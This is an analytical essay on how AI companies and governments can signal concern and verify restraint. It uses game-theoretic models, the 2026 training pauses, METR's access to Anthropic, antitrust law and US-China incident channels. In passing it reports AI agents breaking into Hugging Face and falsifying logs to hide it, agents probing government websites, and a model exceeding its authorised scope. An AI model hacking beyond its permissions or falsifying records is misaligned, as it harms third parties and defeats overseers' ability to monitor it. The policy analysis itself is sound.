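A company that says it is worried about AI can try to prove it by giving something up. This works as a signal only if a company without that concern would refuse to make the same sacrifice, and a large sacrifice doesn't ensure that. Suppose company B will hold back if it trusts company A, and otherwise both will race and get a payoff of 1 each. If A is moderately concerned, B's trust raises A's payoff from 1 to 4, so A would give up as much as 3 to win it. If A is only weakly concerned, it can race while B holds back and get 5, so it would give up as much as 4. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the weakly concerned company would also deter the moderately concerned one.

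A signal therefore has to hurt an unconcerned company more than a concerned one. A delay spent on safety work can do this, because both companies lose time but only the one that fears its own model values the safety work it gets in return.

### How large a gesture has to be

Andrew Kydd, whose models of rational distrust between states appeared earlier, also modelled how states can overcome it. In his model of reassurance, two states play an opening stage before the main one, and each sees whether the other holds back in the opening stage. A state that wants to exploit its rival has to choose between taking what it can at once and holding back so that the rival will trust it later.

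For the two companies, suppose each sees a 1/4 chance that the other is moderately concerned (x is 3) and a 3/4 chance that it is weakly concerned (x is 5). If they chose only once, at the same time, both would race, because a moderately concerned company needs at least a 1/2 chance that the other will hold back. Now suppose the game has an opening stage and a main stage, with the payoffs divided between them. Moderately concerned companies hold back in the main stage only if both companies did so in the opening stage. The table gives each company's average payoff if it expects only moderately concerned rivals to hold back in the opening stage.

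| Opening stage's share of the payoffs | Moderately concerned company | Weakly concerned company |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Gesture 1.45, racing 1.20 | Gesture 1.60, racing 1.40 |
| 55% | Gesture 1.34, racing 1.28 | Gesture 1.45, racing 1.55 |
| 70% | Gesture 1.23, racing 1.35 | Gesture 1.30, racing 1.70 |

A 40 percent gesture doesn't show how concerned a company is, because even a weakly concerned company will make it in order to cheat later, when more is at stake. At 70 percent, even a moderately concerned company finds the gesture too risky, since its rival will probably race and leave it behind. Only a gesture of 50 to 60 percent is one that a moderately concerned company will make and a weakly concerned company won't.

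If t is the chance that the rival is moderately concerned, the gesture has to be at least 4t/(1 + 4t) and at most 3t/(1 + t) of the total. No gesture satisfies both conditions if t is below 1/8. So reassurance needs some initial trust, but much less than the 1/2 the companies would need without the gesture.

### Gorbachev's cuts

Kydd applies his account to the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, stopped nuclear tests that August without waiting for the United States. The Reagan administration didn't join and dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just carried out a series of tests. By Kydd's standard the gesture was too small, since a hostile Soviet Union could also have paused testing for a while.

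Gorbachev's later steps were larger. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted American inspectors. In December 1988, he told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks at the front. But the Soviet Union would remain secure without them even if the West tried to take advantage, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

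Gorbachev needed to save money, but a leader with aggressive aims in Western Europe could have saved it elsewhere, for instance on troops facing China, so his choice of what to cut was still informative about his intentions. Even so, George H. W. Bush's new administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy before it accepted that much had changed.

### The companies' pauses in 2026

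| Act | What the company gave up | Why a company without the concern might do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Time on its most capable models | Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems |
| OpenAI's shelved release | Sales of a finished model | Customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | The delay helps protect its own model from theft |
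| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Some control over what the public learns | The company chooses the evaluators and can redact their findings |

OpenAI's pauses came after serious incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The Associated Press reported that the September pause followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 within about two months, so it probably lost little by shelving the earlier model.

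A rival learns less about a company's motives from a forced pause than from a voluntary one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that OpenAI is willing to join it in holding back. If 90 percent of willing companies and 70 percent of unwilling ones would pause after a breach, seeing OpenAI do so raises the rival's estimate to only 46 percent. If 30 percent of willing companies and 10 percent of unwilling ones would delay training when nothing had gone wrong, seeing OpenAI do that would raise the estimate from 40 to 67 percent, well above the trust threshold of a moderately concerned company.

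Anthropic provides the best example of a voluntary delay. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that he promised to extend it if safety progress was not good enough by January. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over competitors.

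The real loss is smaller because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei concedes will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News. The company's customers also did not have to wait for current products. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be a better signal than the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. A company that doesn't fear its own models would gain little from this, especially from work on how to monitor and align them. Anthropic also promised not to use a newly trained model for research on more capable ones during the first 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself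 decides what counts as that research and what counts as safety work, which the rule allows. Outsiders can't see how strictly it applies this distinction.

Rivals can't see the training delay either, so it does little to reassure them. In a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Relative to the company's size, that was a larger sacrifice than the recent delay, but it could not influence rivals who heard about it only later.

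### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had weakened an older commitment nine months before it announced the delay. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this promise and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

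In the game between A and B, the old promise could have left Anthropic holding back alone, with a payoff of 0. A moderately concerned company would want to escape that outcome, because it prefers to hold back only if its rivals do too. Anthropic could therefore have changed the promise even if its concern was sincere. But the change shows that the company can rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome, and rivals have to allow for that when it makes another.

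The delay in November counts in Anthropic's favour because the weaker policy may not have required one, given that the company's American rivals were so close behind.

### Other explanations for restraint

Commercial interest could explain some of what Anthropic did. Stronger security protects its most valuable property, and a reputation for caution may please customers and legislators. WPXI reports that the company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that a provider of stock indexes was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. But they evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors, which is better evidence that caution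 has a real downside for the company.

David Sacks went further in 2025 and accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it was spreading fear to obtain rules that would suit it, UA.News reports. Critics who make the same charge gained a new argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress leaked. One of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In response to the charge of capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and voters distrust the industry.

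Amodei's proposals only partly fit Sacks's account. Testing and audits do burden small companies more than large ones. But a company that wanted protection would also want a single federal law and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the law. The leaked draft is a reason to check what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for as well as what Amodei writes.

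Rivals don't need to settle all of this. In the game, B has to know whether A prefers joint restraint but doesn't need to know the reason. If A prefers it because regulation would be profitable, B can still safely hold back as long as regulation would stay profitable for A. But a commercial motive may disappear sooner than a fear of catastrophe, so it is a poor basis for a slowdown of several years.

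### Promises that take effect together

A company can also reduce its risk by making a conditional commitment, in which it promises to hold back only if others do. Suppose companies A and B can both make such a promise, that it binds them completely, and that each can see at once what the other does.

| | B promises | B doesn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| A promises | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| A doesn't promise | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

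Neither company can end up holding back alone, so the payoff of 0 is no longer possible. If B promises with probability q, A gets 4q + (1 − q) on average by promising and 1 by not promising. Promising is better for A whenever q is above 0 and no worse when q is 0, so the trust threshold has fallen from 1/2 to 0.

The promise also rules out the payoff x, because no company can keep racing while its rival has stopped. A weakly concerned company would therefore sign too, since it prefers 4 to 1 and can no longer get 5. With a fully binding promise, the companies could cooperate even in what was a prisoner's dilemma, without learning anything about each other's fears. This seriously challenges the claim that cooperation must begin with common knowledge of a shared concern. The companies would still need to know what they had signed and that it would bind them, and a company that preferred joint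 racing to joint restraint would refuse to sign.

An assurance contract extends the idea to larger groups. Each member's promise takes effect only if enough others sign. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked this way. It could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of them. If all six leading American AI companies had to sign, any one of them could block the slowdown, but if five were enough, each would rather be the company that stays out.

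Signing a contract that fails leaves a company no better or worse off, so companies may not bother to sign. In the "dominant assurance contract" that Tabarrok proposed in 1998, an organiser pays those who signed if too few others do, which makes signing strictly better than refusing. A foundation or government could offer AI companies such a payment, though it would have to be large to interest them.

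### What the companies have promised

The promises that AI companies have actually made are far from binding.

| Promise | What would trigger it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI decides which projects qualify |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably slow down | Anthropic "expects" that it would follow |
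| Altman, September 2026 | Other leading companies slow down | He told staff that OpenAI was open to it |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic stops believing that it can build AI safely | Anthropic judges its own belief |

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the oldest of these conditional promises. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes its commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise depends on a rival's progress rather than its restraint, so it would help only if OpenAI fell behind a company it trusted. It has not led OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

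Anthropic's statement is closest to the promise in the table, but it expresses only an expectation, which a rival could not enforce in court. Altman's remarks to his employees, reported by Bloomberg and relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), are even vaguer. None of the four statements names a particular rival or sets a penalty.

These promises can still be useful as descriptions of what each company would want in a contract. Readers abroad have also noticed the terms, and a page published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes the proposed pause as depending on companies in several countries stopping together and on effective verification.

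### What verification adds

So far the promise has been perfectly binding, but if B could cheat in secret, A might end up holding back alone. Suppose both companies have signed and A has some chance of discovering a breach in time. If A does discover it in time, A resumes training and both companies race. Without an agreement, A's payoff is 1.

| Chance that A discovers a breach in time | Confidence in B that A needs before signing | Highest x at which B keeps its promise |
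|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 14% | 7 |
| 90% | 3% | 31 |

If A has no way of checking, a weakly concerned B, with an x of 5, will cheat. If A knew how little B was concerned, A would not sign, but there would still be no slowdown. A 25 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable for the same B. Verification can therefore give a company that is hardly worried a reason to hold back, which knowledge of concern cannot do.

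Verification also protects sincere companies from misunderstanding. If a company keeps releasing models during a slowdown, a worried rival may conclude that it is cheating, when it is only selling models it trained before the slowdown. An inspector could tell which is happening.

The most advanced arrangement for checking an AI company from the inside began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. Amodei had said in September that the company's own reports were not enough because, although they run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers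 or competitors. An evaluator can examine the secret evidence and publish only its conclusions.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. This access goes well beyond what METR had when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report, for which the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

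Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that both companies choose their own evaluators. Evaluators who hope for more work may therefore hesitate to criticize the companies harshly.

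In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, an inconvenient finding for the company. Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. A company that only wanted to look cautious would be unlikely to have given access that led to such a finding, so the finding makes the access more credible as a signal of concern about safety.

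| What a rival would want to know | Best available check in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a training run has started | Evaluators inside the company might see it | A company without evaluators can keep it secret |
| How fast a company is improving its models | METR's study of Anthropic | Depends on an invitation |
| How capable the latest model is | OpenAI's published perplexity figures | Companies calculate perplexity differently |
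| Whether safeguards work | Risk reports and outside tests | A company can write its report to please the reader |

UA.News attributes the point about the weakness in the perplexity figures to OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* expresses doubt that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. It also says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. These checks would be of some use to companies that wanted to keep an agreement, but they would not catch a determined cheat, and none covers a Chinese developer.

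### Competition law

American companies that wanted to sign a conditional contract would face a legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

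The risk depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work when a model fails.

| Version | How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
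| Collective agreement | The companies commit to pause under set conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with one auditor, which triggers the pauses | In between |
| Legal duty | A statute requires tests and pauses | Largely disappears |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective (commitments, notice to the others, verification and penalties) also prove that an agreement exists. Lawyers therefore have the most reason to advise against the contract that requires the least trust.

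Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient about a danger as large as the one from AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. A friendly administration could not fully protect the company, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue.

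This supports the view that law, and not only distrust, keeps the companies from cooperating. But the law is a weaker excuse for doing nothing, because a company can lawfully pause on its own, admit evaluators and publish its reasons, and a rival can decide separately to follow. Altman was right to that extent when he said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption.

Regulators could clarify antitrust law. Felstead reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and that several respondents have asked them to allow for safety work. Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring the pause, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. In June, Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

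### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

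The accord creates no new law and includes no request to slow down. A company that adopts the four layers gets a safer product and a better defence if something goes wrong, even if its rivals ignore them. Signing was therefore weak evidence that a company was willing to hold back. Microsoft is not among the signatories, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips that the others use.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them.

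| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim to" have a board committee review compliance |

These deadlines are more useful than the signatures because they apply to all the companies at once and outsiders can see whether each has hired an auditor. If one company misses the deadline, everyone will know which one. But the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so outsiders won't know how good the audits are.

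Auditors inside all six companies could later verify a conditional slowdown, which would remove one of the main obstacles to it. The auditors would have to agree on what to measure and be free to tell the other companies, or a body that all six trusted, when a company had broken the agreement. But under the accord, each auditor reports to the board committee of the company that hired it.

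## Talks, shared vocabularies and incident alerts between governments

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments resumed official talks about AI. Neither government can put an auditor inside the other country's AI companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, but their officials can ask each other questions. A private meeting reaches far fewer people than a public statement, but it lets participants ask what a speaker means.

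Suppose a Chinese official says that AI must stay under human control. In a private meeting, an American can ask whether it would count as losing control if an agent copied itself to another server without instructions, or if a chatbot helped workers organise a strike. The answers would show what the official means by "control". Either side can also admit to a mistake or a gap in its knowledge, which would be embarrassing at a press conference. If they meet again six months later, each can ask whether the other has done what it said it would.

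Meetings also show each side's priorities, because time is short and each has to choose what to raise. When the American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

Detailed answers are harder to fake than a public warning. Suppose American officials think there is a 40 percent chance that China seriously tests its models for loss of control. If 90 percent of governments that run such tests could answer detailed questions about them convincingly, and only 20 percent of governments that don't could, convincing answers would raise the estimate to 75 percent. In an earlier example, a public warning raised an estimate of a rival's willingness from 40 to only 44 percent. But the first estimate is about testing and the second is about willingness, and a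 government that understands a danger can still race.

The main weakness of private talks is that only the participants gain the shared knowledge, and they still have to convince their own governments.

### How an American idea reached Moscow

Gardels compared the scientists' dialogues on AI to the Pugwash conferences. Participants in those conferences came as individuals and met in private, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. Some of the Soviet scientists there had access to their country's leaders.

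The political scientist Emanuel Adler studied how ideas spread through such contacts in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a group of American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, worked out a theory of arms control. They concluded that missile defences could make both sides less safe. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a surprise attack, the rival would have to build more missiles, and in a crisis each side would have more reason to strike first. The American government adopted much of this theory, and American scientists explained it to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere.

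Soviet leaders were slow to accept it. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, American defence secretary Robert McNamara urged Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit missile defences. Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

Each side already knew that the other feared nuclear war. The Soviet experts learned a theory of what made war more likely, which implied that joint restraint was worth more than they had thought. Adler's case therefore supports the second premise, that each actor prefers restraint if the others restrain themselves, better than the third, that they misjudge one another's concern. American and Chinese experts may need a similar theory of AI, for instance about which test results show that a model is becoming hard to control.

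The conversations' contribution to the treaty is hard to judge. In Adler's account, politicians also had to take up the ideas, first in Washington and then in Moscow. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, since their own defences around Moscow were weak and the Americans might have built better ones. The Soviet Union also signed the convention on biological weapons in the same year as the treaty and then violated it, so agreement on a theory didn't make it trustworthy in general.

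*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes Cold War cases in which rivals shared technical knowledge as well as ideas. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries worked together on methods for checking nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control agreements.

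### A dictionary for rivals

Talks can also produce a shared vocabulary. In 2008, the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in English and Chinese, after almost twenty years of meetings. In 2015, the five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council published another glossary, with China leading the work.

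One word that caused trouble was *weishe*, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence". In English, to deter someone is to frighten them out of doing something. Schelling called using threats to make someone act "compellence". *Weishe* can cover both. An American general who says his country's missiles are only for deterrence means to reassure, but the translation may suggest that they are for intimidation. For decades, Chinese officials condemned nuclear deterrence as a form of blackmail while keeping nuclear weapons to prevent an attack on China, which could have seemed hypocritical to an American who knew only the English word.

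A glossary can clear up that misunderstanding, but the two governments could still disagree about whether American missiles are there to intimidate China.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank, has called for a common set of terms for AI risks. The trouble over "control" and "super intelligence" shows the need for one. Definitions would probably be most useful if they included borderline cases. For example, the two governments would have to decide whether "AI incident" includes an agent that escapes from a test but does no damage before its operators stop it. If only one government thinks it does, that government will expect warnings that the other sees no reason to send. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, so that each country can use the other's records.

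### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 produced no major agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as closer to setting up a forum for talks than to getting results. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required neither country to give up anything it wanted, but Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, explains that China was wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing meant departing from the position of Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

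Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met three times in seven months. After each meeting, the two governments gave separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same two things, under a different name |
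| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions | The two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The US and Chinese accounts of the Beijing summit are compatible but have little in common. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the protocol as a measure against terrorists and criminals. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry describes a series of meetings. It names no particular danger and mentions promoting AI's development as well as governing it.

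The first of those meetings took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariffs and investment. Including AI in the trade talks may have made the meeting easier to arrange, but it also makes it harder to keep safety separate from trade bargaining.

The Washington summit produced the clearest agreement. Both governments published accounts within hours of each other. Apart from the dispute over the name of the technology, the two accounts describe the same dialogue and channel, so each government could be sure that the other knew what it had agreed to. CBS News reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. But as Berkowitz noted at the time, it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the AI channel or what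 each side would tell the other.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides in Shenzhen to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Ten days later, he counted an agreement on military AI among the trip's major achievements, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) doesn't mention it either. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

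Bessent's descriptions of the military agreement differ. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably neither of the others. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is arguably involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

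If Trump and Xi did agree in conversation to keep humans in charge of military AI, they may have common knowledge of that agreement. Their officers and the next leaders of the two countries don't, because they have no text to consult. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

### The chip rule of 16 November

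Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule covers data centres outside China where Chinese organisations rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the meeting, and that their departments helped to draft the latest restrictions. Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks.

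Trump's own remarks were consistent with this. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI. In September he had said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up", a position that allows little sharing of technical knowledge.

All of this is consistent with what the two governments had agreed. Both gain from an incident channel and from human control of weapons even while they compete, and Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". But a joint slowdown would require China to believe that the United States would accept limits on itself, and the chip rule is stronger evidence of American intentions than the talks are. The rule has real costs for American companies that rent out computing power, whereas Trump gave up very little by agreeing to a dialogue.

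China didn't cancel the AI discussions in protest, perhaps because its leaders value them for the sake of safety. But Xi had good reason to keep the summit friendly whatever he thought about AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump is Xi's best option.

### How an incident alert would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company, as in the earlier example. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

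The American government can't warn China about a break-in by AI agents until it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Even a company that wants to comply may not know what its agents have done. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If they had attacked a Chinese power company instead, the United States might not have known to warn China for a week.

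Next, the government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thinks an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered the power company's network and did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The low threshold might produce so many trivial alerts that officials stopped reading them, while the high one might mean that an alert arrived after China had found the agent and drawn its own conclusions.

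The two governments could avoid part of this problem by listing events in advance. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A list for AI incidents would be harder to write, because a stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash could each count as one.

An incident alert has to arrive quickly, and the other government has to answer it. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. Washington and Beijing already have a hotline between their leaders and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that these leave gaps in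 speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Resilience was a problem in February 2023, when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The right contact depends on the incident. If an American military drone malfunctioned in the South China Sea, an example from a 2024 Lawfare article, the Chinese armed forces would need to know. For the power company, Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

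The last step is to decide what the alert should contain. Even an attacker could claim that a break-in was an accident, so the claim alone is not very reassuring. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the break-in was deliberate, and then receives one of three responses.

| What China receives | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after a deliberate attack | China's new estimate that it was deliberate |
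|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim that it was an accident | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| A warning that explains how to find and stop the agent | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Nothing, when China expected such a warning | 10% | 95% | 90% |

The second message is convincing because an attacker would spoil its own attack by sending it. The third row shows how an alert system could make matters worse. Once China expects a useful warning after every accident, it will take silence as a sign of an attack, even if the American company hasn't noticed what its agent did. Governments therefore need reliable domestic reporting before they can trust the channel.

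A useful warning may also reveal secrets. To explain how the agent got in, the Americans might have to describe a software flaw that also exists in their own power grid. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could agree beforehand that an alert will include the time, the affected systems and how to recognise the agent, but not the model's design. The Americans would still have to decide whether to disclose the software flaw, which China needs to know about to fix.

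### How much to attempt

Governments that want to cooperate more closely have to consider what a rival could gain from it. Bucknall and colleagues examine four dangers of joint work on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then compare four areas of work.

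| Area | Example | A danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing power a company used for training | Inspectors may also learn how a data centre protects itself | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each country may push for standards that suit its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
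| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also help improve it | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues compare only the dangers and leave the benefits to later research. But verification looks attractive for its benefits too. Even a modest chance of discovery can make cheating on a slowdown not worth the risk, and governments are more likely to trust a method that their own experts helped to develop. A jointly developed method could contain a backdoor that lets one side fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying people to find flaws. Developing a method together wouldn't oblige either government to let the other use it.

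Bessent's plan for Shenzhen started with testing methods, which belong to one of the harder areas. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also recommends sharing approaches to testing whether a model can find new pathogens or evade its operator's control. He accepts that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. But he argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is reasonable, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, and officials who fear China would estimate the gain in capability very differently from officials who fear AI. Sheehan's fallback is to discuss only broad approaches to testing, which avoids much of the danger but would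 also teach each side less.

This exchange is part of what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because this serves its own security, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required. Talks would help both countries build safer systems and would show each what the other was doing. Without such information, he writes, leaders will assume that the other side is ignoring safety in order to win.

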